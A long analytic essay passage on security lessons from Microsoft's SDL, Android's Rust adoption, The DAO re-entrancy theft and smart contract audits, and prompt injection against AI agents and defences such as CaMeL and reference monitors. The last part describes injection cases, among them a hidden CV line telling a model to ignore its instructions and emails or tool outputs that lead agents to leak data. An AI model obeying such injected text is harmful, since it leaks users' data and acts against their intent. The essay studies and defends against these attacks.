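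A more basic problem with using these figures to judge training is that Microsoft had also turned off many features by default in Windows Server 2003. This helped customers, because a flaw in a disabled feature is much harder to attack, but it does not show that programmers were making fewer mistakes. The two service packs also followed an intensive search for flaws in existing code, so the later falls could reflect one thorough clean-up. Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but considered it too early for firm claims.

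Microsoft kept repeating old mistakes after the halt. CERIAS's *What security push?*, written five years later, accepts that the code had improved but points to a new buffer overflow and to another recent flaw that closely resembled one the company had known about for years. The article also questions whether anyone had tested what the engineers learned from their training.

Miller (2020), a security engineer at Microsoft, reported that memory-safety flaws made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company repaired each year from 2006 to 2019. A steady share does not show whether the number of flaws rose or fell, and the SDL may have reduced every type equally. But after more than a decade of mandatory training and review, memory-safety flaws still made up as large a share as before. Miller gave the example of a memory-safety flaw that he himself had put into the core of Windows in 2016,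 although he obviously already knew about such flaws.

Microsoft also changed its tools, for example by adding a C++ compiler option that places a check value near the return address and stops the program if an overflow alters it. In Microsoft's 2022 retrospective, the security engineer Lee Holmes describes how ordinary developers could block whole classes of attack by turning on a few such options. These protections limit what an attacker can do with an overflow, but they don't fix the faulty code.

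### Android changes the language

Android's developers had also used the conventional defences, including scanning code with tools and fixing flaws promptly, but memory-safety flaws still made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019.

Rewriting an operating system in a memory-safe language had long been impractical. Android already used Java, which is memory-safe, but its lower layers need closer control over memory and timing than Java allows. Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, offers control similar to that of C++. Its compiler rejects code that breaks its rules for using memory, and run-time checks stop programs from writing past the end of a buffer. Developers can bypass some of these protections only inside blocks marked `unsafe`, which hold about 4% of Android's Rust code. Counting the adoption lag for low-level software from 1972 would be unfair, because programmers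 had long known to check lengths but had no widely usable language that did it for them.

Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to ThreatDown, a security company's site. The number was below 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), and memory-safety flaws had fallen to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 the share fell below 20% for the first time. Because the number fell along with the share, a rise in other kinds of flaw cannot explain the change.

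Google achieved this without rewriting most of the old code. Developers and outside researchers keep finding and repairing flaws in old code, so the number of flaws falls unless new code adds more. Suppose that a system contains 1,000 memory-safety flaws and that people find and fix a quarter of the remaining ones each year. If developers also add 250 each year, the total never falls. If they add none, people fix 250 in the first year, about 188 in the second, 141 in the third and 59 in the sixth. Old code that has survived years of attack is also a poor candidate for rewriting, since a rewrite can introduce other bugs.

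Rust cannot account for the whole decline. According to Vander Stoep's figures, Google's developers added far more C++ than Rust to Android from 2020 to 2022, while the yearly number of flaws fell by more than half. Greater use of Java and Kotlin, a similar language, probably helped, and better testing and other defences may have too. Rust is a more convincing explanation for the continued fall after 2022, when its use grew quickly and the amount of new C++ declined.

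Google has found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Android's Rust, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. This comparison overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had many more years to find flaws in the older code. But even if Rust's rate were a hundred times higher, it would still be far below the rate for C and C++.

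Rust also seems to have sped up development. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of programmers, though the projects that chose Rust may have been easier in other ways. If the result holds, Android's managers did not face the choice between features and security that Gates described in 2002.

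### What a single company could order

CERT had to persuade thousands of separate organisations, each with its own deadlines and old code. The C standards committee did not remove `gets` until 2011, 23 years after the worm, partly because existing programs used it. Gates, by contrast, could stop work on Windows within weeks and make security review a condition of release. Microsoft also had a strong reason to pay for this, because Code Red and Nimda had led some customers to reconsider using its web server.

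Howard's team had offered much of the same advice before the memo, but it lacked the authority to make every product group set aside time to follow it. Orders also had limits, and Lipner (2019), in *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, attributed much of the SDL's success to a security team that helped developers instead of measuring their compliance, and to developers' own acceptance that security mattered.

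Microsoft used its authority to require thousands of engineers to keep spotting the same mistake in every release, while Google used its authority to introduce Rust into Android. Rust's compiler catches most such mistakes before the code runs, even if the developer is tired or new to the job. Howard himself now urges developers to move away from C and C++, according to daily.dev's *25 Years of the Microsoft SDL* (2026), a summary of one of his talks.

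Google's engineers still needed training. Vander Stoep suspects that Rust code reviews sped up between 2023 and 2024 because the team had become more expert in the language. The one potential vulnerability, a buffer overflow in software that reads images, was in `unsafe` code, and Google responded by preparing a new course on writing such code. Google caught the flaw before public release, and Android's standard memory allocator, the component that gives programs memory, would have prevented attackers from exploiting it. But in November 2025 Google was still working with other Android phone makers to make that allocator mandatory.

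## Smart contracts and the theft from The DAO

Microsoft and Google could fix a flaw after release with an update, but the developer of a smart contract usually cannot. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly so that no single party can alter it. The program can hold money and pay it out by its own rules, and on a public blockchain such as Ethereum, anyone can call its functions. In June 2016, somebody exploited a fault in one contract to take tens of millions of dollars. A researcher had warned about that kind of fault almost two years earlier, and developers could fix it by reordering a few steps.

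Smart contracts are permanent by design, since users trust them partly because nobody can change the rules later. *Making smart contracts smarter* (2017) notes that developers can prepare for upgrades by having one contract call another, but the original code stays on the blockchain for good. *Security Aspects of Distributed Ledger Technologies*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), concludes that contracts need a way to shut down, but adds that an attacker who gains control of this function can strand or steal the money.

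The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. Investors paid in ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to fund. The company Slock.it wrote the code. By late May 2016 the fund had raised 11.5 million ether, worth about $150 million, according to Hacking Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016). This was 16% of all ether in existence.

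### How the theft worked

Re-entrancy occurs when a program calls a function again before the function's first run has finished updating its records. Suppose that a fund holds 100 ether, of which 10 belong to the attacker. Its withdrawal function has three steps:

1. Look up the investor's recorded balance, and stop if it is zero.
2. Pay that amount to the investor.
3. Set the recorded balance to zero.

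An investor can be a contract, and on Ethereum a payment to a contract can trigger that contract's code. The attacker writes a contract that responds to each payment by starting another withdrawal.

| What happens | Recorded balance | Total paid to attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker asks to withdraw | 10 | 0 |
| The fund pays 10, and the attacker's contract asks again | 10 | 10 |
| The fund finds a balance of 10, pays, and gets another request | 10 | 20 |
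| The fund pays again, and the attacker's contract stops asking | 10 | 30 |
| All three runs reach step 3 | 0 | 30 |

The attacker has taken 20 ether that belonged to other people, and could have taken more by asking more times. The repair is to swap the last two steps. The fund notes that it owes 10, sets the record to zero and only then pays. When the attacker's contract asks again, the fund finds a balance of zero and stops. (If the payment fails, the function must also cancel the change to the record, or an honest investor would lose the 10.)

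The real attack used a more complicated function called "split", which let investors leave The DAO by moving their share into a new "child" fund. While the theft was still under way, Ethereum's co-founder explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) that the attacker was calling "split" from inside itself and collecting ether each time. *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (Hacking Distributed, 2016) put the loss that day at more than 2 million ether, or $40 million. A day later, *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million* (Morris, 2016) put it at about a third of the fund.

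The DAO's own rules locked money in a child fund for 27 days, which gave Ethereum's users time to respond. On 20 July most of them switched to a version of the blockchain that returned the money. Others kept the original, now called Ethereum Classic. Undoing a mistake in one contract had split the network and undermined the main selling point of smart contracts. On the day of the theft, Hacking Distributed had asked how a smart contract is better than a paper one if people can reverse it.

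### A familiar bug in unfamiliar terms

Herlihy argues in *Blockchains From a Distributed Computing Perspective* that the fault was a classic mistake in concurrent programming, where parts of a program run at the same time. In the 1970s Tony Hoare and Per Brinch Hansen developed the monitor, which protects shared data with a lock. Only the part of the program that holds the lock can use the data, and the others must wait.

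To check that a monitor is correct, a programmer uses an invariant, a statement that must be true whenever no function holds the monitor's lock. In a fund, the invariant might be that each recorded balance equals what the fund owes that investor. A function may make the invariant false while it holds the lock, but it must make it true again before releasing the lock, whether it has finished or is pausing to wait for something.

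Herlihy treats a payment to another contract as a pause of this kind. The fund has no explicit lock, but the payment lets other code run while the function is half finished. The fund has then paid out 10 ether but still records that it owes 10, so the invariant is false when the attacker's code runs. Herlihy thinks any undergraduate who had taken a concurrent programming course would recognize this mistake. He says it surprised expert programmers because they met it in the language of smart contracts. Ethereum runs transactions one at a time, which made it seem that contract developers could ignore concurrency.

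He finds a similar mistake in ERC20, a widely used standard for issuing digital tokens. Suppose Alice has allowed Bob to take 1,000 of her tokens and then decides to reduce his allowance to 100. Bob sees her pending change and gets his transaction processed first, taking 1,000 tokens. Her change then sets his allowance to 100, and he takes another 100, for a total of 1,100. The standard overwrites the old allowance without checking whether Bob has already used it. Many developers now work around this by requiring Alice to set the allowance to zero before she can set a new one.

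Herlihy diagnosed The DAO's mistake in hindsight, but his diagnosis is more convincing because he found the same kind of mistake in a separate design. His explanation of why people missed the mistake is less complete, because some had noticed it in advance.

### The warnings

Computer scientist Andrew Miller warned about re-entrancy in August 2014, according to *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (Sirer, 2026). Early in 2015 Ethereum hired the security firm Least Authority, where Miller and others examined its design. Their report showed how a payment in a sample crowdfunding contract could set off a second round of refunds. It recommended learning from programmers who work with capabilities, the tokens of authority that Hardy had favoured in 1988. Knowledge from this older field had therefore reached Ethereum, in the field's own terms, before The DAO existed.

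Ethereum Foundation (2015) published the report that July and pointed out its advice for contract developers. But the report was mainly about mining and transaction fees, so someone building an investment fund had little reason to read it closely. The firm's own announcement (Miller, Warner and colleagues, in *Ethereum*) was also reassuring, describing most of the hazards of combining contracts as "readily fixed".

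The best-known warning came on 27 May 2016, three weeks before the theft, when Sirer and two colleagues called for a moratorium on The DAO's funding decisions. They listed seven concerns, all about voting and incentives. For example, an investor who voted on a project could not leave the fund until the vote ended. Anyone who disliked a project therefore had a reason to leave rather than vote against it, so bad projects could win. By 2 June the call had become a proposal on The DAO's wiki, *Proposal #5* (ChristophM, 2016).

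Sirer's 2026 article suggests that the call also covered re-entrancy, but re-entrancy was not on the published list. A pause in funding would not have closed the "split" function, but might have given the developers time to repair it.

Others did warn about the actual flaw. CIO's *A blockchain 'smart contract' could cost investors millions* reports that it was public more than a week before the theft. According to CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016), a forum user called Eththrowa then confirmed that The DAO's code contained the flaw. Slock.it posted a link to a fix the next day. On 12 June, five days before the attack began, Slock.it's founder, Stephan Tual, announced that no DAO funds were at risk.

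Slock.it had heard of the remedy, accepted that it was relevant and started to apply it, but it corrected the order of steps only in the function that paid out rewards. The "split" function called that function and still updated the investor's balance last, so the attack would have worked on the repaired version too.

Slock.it had the code reviewed. Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) quotes the company expressing confidence in checks by the community and a private security audit. The designer of Solidity, the language the code was written in, had also looked at it. A reviewer who read one function at a time could easily have missed a fault that depended on how two functions interacted.

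### What developers could find five years later

By 2021 the theft was famous among smart contract developers. That summer, for *Exploring Security Practices of Smart Contract Developers* (2022), Sharma, Zhou and colleagues asked 29 of these developers to each review one of two contracts, both of which contained two planted flaws. Ten had less than a year's experience with Solidity, and 19 had two to five years. Each had 25 minutes and could use any website or tool.

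Newer developers found 15% of the flaws on average, and experienced developers found 55%. Reviewers caught re-entrancy most often, but only 53% of those whose contract contained it found it. Thirteen of the 29 reviewers found no flaws.

Access to good information did not ensure that developers found the flaws. One developer searched for "Reentrancy" in a respected library of sample contracts, read several examples and concluded that the contract had no major problems. Another found both flaws in the same contract. He compared it with the library line by line, suspected the withdrawal function and confirmed his suspicion with a tool that scans code for known faults. Several others used such tools and still missed flaws.

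Six of the eight developers who found both of their flaws had formal training in smart contracts, while ten of the 13 who found none had relied on sources such as YouTube and Stack Overflow. The sample is too small to show that training helped, and people who seek out courses may be more careful to begin with. The time limit also made the task harder than a normal review.

In interviews, 83% of the developers did not name security as a top priority. Some said they had to ship quickly, some that they had copied a popular project which others had already checked, and some that an auditor would look at the code later. The last two reasons are sensible for any one developer, but they fail if everybody relies on someone else to check the code.

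### Libraries and safer arithmetic

Two days after the theft, Buterin (2016) predicted in *Thinking About Smart Contract Security* that progress would come in layers and that no single technology would solve everything. He proposed standard components, compiler warnings, waiting periods before large payments and mathematical proofs that a contract has certain properties. He also considered banning re-entrancy, but thought this would probably create new surprises. For instance, an exchange that handles any token has to call token contracts that its developer has never seen.

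Hacking Distributed's *Reentrancy Woes in Smart Contracts* favoured a default ban on re-entrancy that developers could switch off, and expected it to affect very few contracts. The article analysed a 31-line contract that checked its own accounting but was still open to a re-entrancy attack. If careful programmers could get 31 lines wrong, a safe default seemed better than more advice. Ethereum did not adopt the ban. The *Security Considerations* section of Solidity's official documentation still warns that any payment gives control to the recipient, so developers have to put the steps in the right order or add a lock.

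Shared libraries make this easier. OpenZeppelin publishes free contracts for common tasks, including tokens, access control and a lock against re-entrancy. About half of the developers Sharma and colleagues interviewed reused such open-source code. But developers must still remember to add the lock to every function that needs it.

Integer overflow did get a safe default. Computers store numbers in a fixed amount of space, so a number that grows too large wraps round to zero, like a car's mileage counter. If a contract can only store numbers up to 255, a user with one token can send 128 tokens to each of two people. The contract checks whether the user has enough tokens for the total, but 256 wraps round to zero, so the check passes. One of the contracts in the 2021 test had this flaw, with much larger numbers, and only 29% of its reviewers found it, the lowest rate for any of the four flaws.

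For years, developers guarded against overflow with a library called SafeMath, which protected only the calculations where they used it. Since version 0.8, released in December 2020, the Solidity compiler has automatically added checks to ordinary arithmetic that cancel the transaction if a number overflows. These checks catch the flaw that human reviewers were worst at finding, but they do not protect contracts that were deployed earlier or written in other languages.

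### What audits achieve

According to Sirer, paid audits became standard practice after the theft from The DAO. Auditors read the code, run tools on it and report flaws for the developer to fix before launch. An audit usually cost about $30,000 to $40,000 at the time of Sharma and colleagues' study.

In *Auditing Smart Contracts* (2023, revised October 2025), Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues tested whether audits prevent thefts. They matched nearly 10,000 audit reports to more than 4,000 financial services built on smart contracts. At first sight, audited services were more likely to suffer a theft than unaudited ones, probably because complicated and risky services have more reason to buy audits.

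When the researchers compared audited services with similar unaudited ones, the difference disappeared, but they still found no benefit. In August 2022 the FBI urged investors to check that a service had been audited, which led some services to buy audits for reasons unrelated to their own risk. The researchers then studied these audits and found no measurable effect on thefts either. With only about 200 hacked services in the data, though, they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

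One method found no advantage in hiring a leading audit firm, while two others linked these firms to fewer and smaller thefts. One of those two relied on the release of ChatGPT, after which teams that kept their code on the website GitHub hired fewer leading auditors. It assumes that ChatGPT changed those teams' risk of theft only by changing whom they hired. If thieves also used ChatGPT to search the teams' code for flaws, the test would overstate the auditors' benefit. The study also defines the leading firms by market share, which may not match skill.

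Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report flaws in a running service, had more consistent results. Services that adopted one had fewer and smaller thefts afterwards. Survival may explain part of this, because nearly 80% of thefts happened within six months of launch, and a service that starts a programme after that has already passed its most dangerous period.

When an audited service suffered a theft, its auditor lost about 4.2 percentage points of market share within three months, but the researchers found no significant loss after six months.

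### Where the losses are now

*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares what auditors find with what thieves exploit. Beyer collected 23,818 published findings from 22 audit firms, along with 218 thefts worth $7.76 billion, from January 2022 to March 2026. He works for an audit firm.

| Type of flaw or attack | Share of audit findings | Share of money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in a contract's logic | 14.6% | 3.8% |
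| Access control | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Arithmetic, including overflow | 5.4% | 3.7% |
| Manipulated prices | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Re-entrancy | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Stolen private keys | Negligible | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | Negligible | 19.5% |

Re-entrancy now accounts for 14 of the 218 thefts. *What are the Actual Flaws in Important Smart Contracts* (2019) cites an earlier study in which it made up over 65% of exploits. The exploits in that study took less than 10,000 ether in total, so it evidently left out The DAO, and the two figures are not directly comparable. Re-entrancy's share has probably declined, but these data cannot show how much of the decline is due to libraries, tools, audits or thieves finding easier methods.

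Most of the arithmetic losses came from one theft in 2025, of $223 million from a service called Cetus. Cetus ran on Sui, a blockchain whose contracts are not written in Solidity, so Solidity's automatic checks could not have helped.

The largest losses now come from outside the contract's code. A private key is a secret number that authorises payments, and a thief who steals one can take money without finding a bug. In February 2025 thieves took $1.44 billion from the exchange Bybit by tricking the people who approved its transactions into accepting a disguised upgrade to a contract. Auditors had checked the contract but not the screen on which those people approved the change. The Bybit theft accounts for nearly all the losses from phishing, so phishing's share of total losses could be very different in another period.

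The Bybit theft also shows a drawback of making contracts easier to correct. Developers increasingly make contract code replaceable, which allows repairs but gives attackers another target. Flaws in upgrades and initial set-up rose from about 4% of audit findings in 2022 to about 11% in 2025.

Of the 218 thefts, 105 were from services that had had at least one public audit. The count leaves out audited services that were never robbed, so it does not show that audits fail. Beyer argues that most of the audited victims lost money in ways that a code audit does not cover, and he puts nine of the 12 largest cases in this group, leaving three that an audit might have caught. But those nine include an $80 million re-entrancy theft from the services Fei and Rari in 2022. It exploited the same kind of flaw as the theft from The DAO six years earlier, and the loss was larger.

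### The case for outsiders

Despite the theft from The DAO, Herlihy also makes a case against newcomers deferring to established researchers. He argues that radical innovation often comes more easily from outside a research community than from inside. Bitcoin, the first blockchain currency, came from a 2008 paper published under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. The paper had no formal model, rigorous proofs or performance figures, and Herlihy doubts that a leading conference on distributed computing would have accepted it.

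Established practice would also have misled Nakamoto. Most earlier research on getting computers to agree assumed that each participant had a reliable identity, because otherwise one person could pose as thousands and win every vote. Nakamoto wanted a system that anybody could join, so participants had to solve puzzles that took a lot of computation instead of proving who they were. Although Nakamoto was an outsider, the idea of using such puzzles came from earlier research by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, who had invented them to deter spam.

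Herlihy's only example is a success, and he does not count the outsiders who ignored established research and failed. Still, Bitcoin shows that a newcomer can have a good reason to reject an old assumption. Nakamoto gave up reliable identities because Bitcoin could not have been built with them. The DAO's developers had no such reason to pay investors before updating their balances, since the correct order would have left every feature of the fund intact.

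## Prompt injection and the comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in material that a language model reads, so that the model acts against its user's or developer's intent. Suppose a recruiter uses a language model to screen job applications. For each candidate, the software joins the text of the CV to an instruction to score it against the job's requirements, and sends the result to the model. One candidate has added a line to the CV instructing the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The line is hidden from the recruiter, perhaps in white letters on a white page, but the model reads it and may follow it.

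An agent can do more harm than a screening program because it can act on what it reads. Anthropic gives the example of an email in which an attacker has hidden a request for the last month of a company's internal messages. If an employee's agent reads the email while summarising the inbox, it may forward the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people.

Simon Willison, a programmer, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection. He had helped to create Django, a web framework with safe defaults for SQL. Knowledge of SQL injection therefore reached AI agent development almost immediately, through someone who understood it well.

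### Why the SQL remedy does not carry over

David C, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), used the CV example in December 2025 to argue that the comparison is dangerous. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflows all occur when a computer treats data as an instruction.
2. Engineers can prevent these attacks because the underlying systems process data and instructions differently. A parameterised query, for example, ensures that a database never interprets a visitor's text as part of a command.
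3. A language model has no such distinction to enforce. It receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens, and predicts which token is likely to come next.
4. Developers can train a model to give priority to their instructions, mark where outside text begins and ends, or scan that text for attacks. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but cannot rule it out.
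5. Developers should therefore assume that some attacks will succeed, and limit the damage.

The third step describes only how current models work, so a future model might separate the two reliably. David C says only that a complete remedy may never come. Some of the older remedies were also incomplete. For example, processors can mark an area of memory as data so that nothing in it runs, but attackers responded by stringing together pieces of code already in the program, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes.

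David C wrote the article partly because he had seen many colleagues with web security experience misunderstand prompt injection in this way. A developer who remembers how well parameterised queries prevent SQL injection may expect an equivalent for prompt injection, buy a product that promises one, and give an agent access that is safe only if the product never fails.

He prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after Hardy's compiler, which used its authority for the wrong person. Developers could repair the compiler, but he thinks they can only reduce the risk from a model. One rule he recommends, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's permissions should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, the model that reads a CV could return a score but not send invitations or open other candidates'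 files. The hidden line might still get the applicant an interview, but it could do little else.

David C also advises developers to log what their agents do, because an attacker will probably need several attempts and the failed ones may give warning. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk.

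### Treating the model as untrusted

An operating system checks a program's request to open a file against rules that the program cannot change. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends the same arrangement for agents. The model proposes an action, and separate software, called a reference monitor, allows or blocks it under a fixed policy. The monitor should stop a forbidden action whether it results from an attack, a mistake or the model's own faulty objectives.

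The paper's evidence is its eleven attacks on real products, including the one on Claude Code. They violated five principles:

| Principle | Attacks that violated it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: keep sensitive information out of untrusted places | 11 | An assistant put private data into a link that led to the attacker's server |
| Least privilege | 6 | A programming agent could make its entire file system public |
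| Complete mediation: check every request | 3 | A program passed a model's output to the user's terminal without checking it for hidden commands |
| Tamper resistance: protect the rules and the software that enforces them | 2 | An agent could edit its own list of commands that needed no approval |
| Allowance for human error | 2 | A web page led an agent through a trick that criminals had used on people |

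These numbers are minimums, because the paper's summary leaves out a few violations that appear in its descriptions of individual attacks. They are also weak evidence of how common each fault is in agents generally. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher and an author of *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, first published ten of the eleven attacks, so the list reflects what he looked for. The score of eleven out of eleven for information flow is unsurprising, since the paper counts an agent's acceptance of instructions from an unknown source as a violation.

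The examples are still useful because some of the faults had ordinary fixes that don't depend on solving prompt injection. A developer can make a settings file read-only for the agent, or have the system refuse to open files containing secret keys unless the task requires them.

### Why open-ended tasks are harder to restrict

Restricting the recruiter's model is easy because it has one fixed job, but a general-purpose agent gets a new job with every request. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. GitLab is a site where programmers keep code and track problems. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but not touch anything else in the user's account. This rule is clear, but nobody could have written it before the user typed the request.

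The user then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent's permissions have to change, but its context, the text it is working from, may already contain comments by strangers. Clearing the context first would be safe, but it would also remove the information the agent had gathered.

A ban on following any instruction found in outside text would be too strict. Issue 745 might say that it depends on another issue, and a good summary would then cover both. Agents also learn to use new tools by reading instructions. Web browsers have a similar problem when a page loads code from another site, so they check where the code came from and restrict what it can reach. But an agent often has no reliable record of where an instruction came from, and developers have no equally firm way to limit what an instruction can affect once the model has read it.

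Developers could ask another language model to write the rules for each task, but that model can also make mistakes or be manipulated by an attack. If it refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker will look for the 1% it allows. Some rules are also hard to write in any formal language. "Do not share sensitive data" is clear enough to a colleague, but a program needs a list of what counts as sensitive, and that depends on who is asking and why.

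Even a good rule needs a suitable place to apply it. Many browser agents work by moving a pointer and clicking, and a rule about clicks is almost useless because the same click can close a window or delete an account. ceLLMate, a system for confining browser agents, instead checks the messages that the browser sends to a website, which show what the agent is about to do regardless of how it clicked. Desktop programs other than browsers often have no comparable messages to check.

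Information-flow control has a different difficulty. It attaches labels such as "private" or "untrusted" to data and tracks them as the data moves through a program. In ordinary software, a system can often track which variables contributed to a result, but a language model mixes everything in its context, so the safe assumption is that each output depends on every input. Suppose an assistant reads the user's calendar and a public web page, then drafts an email about the page. The draft must be labelled both "private" and "untrusted", even if it contains nothing from the calendar. Later outputs inherit both labels, and soon a rule against sending private data blocks nearly every email. People can authorise exceptions, but an agent becomes less useful the more often it has to ask.

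### CaMeL, a transfer that mostly worked

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues from Google and ETH Zurich, addressed part of this difficulty with CaMeL, a system that keeps outside text away from the model that makes decisions. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison wrote that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" in the two and a half years before CaMeL. Christoph Kern, the Google engineer who had argued for safe defaults against cross-site scripting, was one of CaMeL's ten inventors.

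CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, which uses two language models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes from a meeting and email a summary to a colleague, Maria.

1. A planning model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Maria.
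2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. A separate, quarantined model writes the summary. It has no tools, so hidden text in the notes might spoil the summary but cannot make the model send anything.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks where the data came from and who may see it.

The last step matters when outside text supplies part of an action. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to an address in the notes, an attacker could have changed that address without altering the program. A rule limiting who may receive private data would have blocked the email.

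Most of these parts are old. The fixed program applies control-flow integrity, the principle that a program should follow only the paths its policy allows. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension that adds checks before a plan runs, traces CaMeL's data labels to work on capabilities published in 1982. A capability here is a label on data, whereas Hardy's was a token that let its holder use a file. But CaMeL also needs a model that can turn a request into a working program, so developers could not have adopted it much before such models existed.

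CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks, in which a coordinating agent divided the work among four specialised agents. When every agent used CaMeL, the share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by 13.4 points. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any tool output, so it cannot adapt to unexpected results. The researchers also had to describe the format of each tool's output in advance. They switched off the data rules in the fourth step, so an organisation that used those rules might see a larger drop.

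Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a security gap between agents that each followed CaMeL's design correctly. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants' details to be sent to a colleague. The summary contained an instruction that the researchers had planted in the applicants' database. The coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into a sentence addressed to the messaging agent, which treated the whole sentence as its user's request and also sent the details to an outside address.

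The coordinating agent had made the old SQL mistake of joining an instruction and untrusted text into one string. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' revised version, sends the instruction and the data separately, and its software rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. The receiving agent's planning model is never given the data. This fix applies the familiar idea behind parameterised queries, which works here because ordinary software keeps the instruction and the data apart.

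In a separate test, 12.9% of planted attacks succeeded on average without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it, and none with the revised version. On the professional tasks, the revision lowered the two strongest models' scores by less than one additional percentage point.

CaMeL is harder to use with agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planning model cannot look at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for the simpler tasks in earlier tests of CaMeL. The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

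An attacker still cannot add a step to such a plan, but can deceive the model that reads the screen. If an advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the agent may take the branch for closing the notice and click on the advertisement. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Attackers got around protected memory in a similar way, by using code that was already there.

Developers can avoid much of this drawback by building agents that do less. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) describes a paper in which 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft propose designs that deliberately prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 128 papers and describes a general trade-off between an agent's flexibility and its security.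 A narrow agent is often enough, as it is for the recruiter, and a developer can then apply least privilege much as a phone app's developer would.

### The case for better models

According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, most researchers have focused on making the model itself resist attacks. This approach has large advantages. A model that ignores malicious instructions can still change its plan as it works, and nobody has to define in advance what counts as sensitive.

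Models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. On an earlier test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given ten attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 33.6% of cases, and those given 100 succeeded in 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that, on a newer Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in 0.7% of cases with ten attempts and 1.0% with 15. Among other companies' models, the lowest rate with 15 attempts was 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. The old and new tests used different attacks, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of Claude's improvement.

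The newer test uses a fixed set of 1,804 attacks. Anthropic also reported results from an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained against earlier Claude models. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 programming scenarios.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Trained attacker: successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success | Same, with added detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
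| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best against the fixed attacks, but against the trained attacker it did hardly better than Fable 5 and much worse than Opus 5. Claude Sonnet 5 did best against the trained attacker, which succeeded in only seven of the 40 scenarios. The trained attacker had unrealistic advantages, since it had practised on the same scenarios and nobody blocked it after repeated failures. Even so, a good score against known attacks is evidently a poor predictor of how a model will do against an attacker who adapts, and Anthropic gives the same warning.

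Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test, but added that the model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

Other companies' figures are hard to compare with these. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against attacks that arrived directly through the chat but a higher one against attacks through tools and outside content. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* says that OpenAI had tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, only on known attacks through one kind of connection. It also reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time against the model alone,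 but 0.5% of the time with Anthropic's added safeguards.

A low failure rate is less reassuring when an attacker can send the same email to thousands of agents, because even a small chance of failure each time can make at least one failure likely. Kern's argument against relying on programmers' care therefore applies here too.

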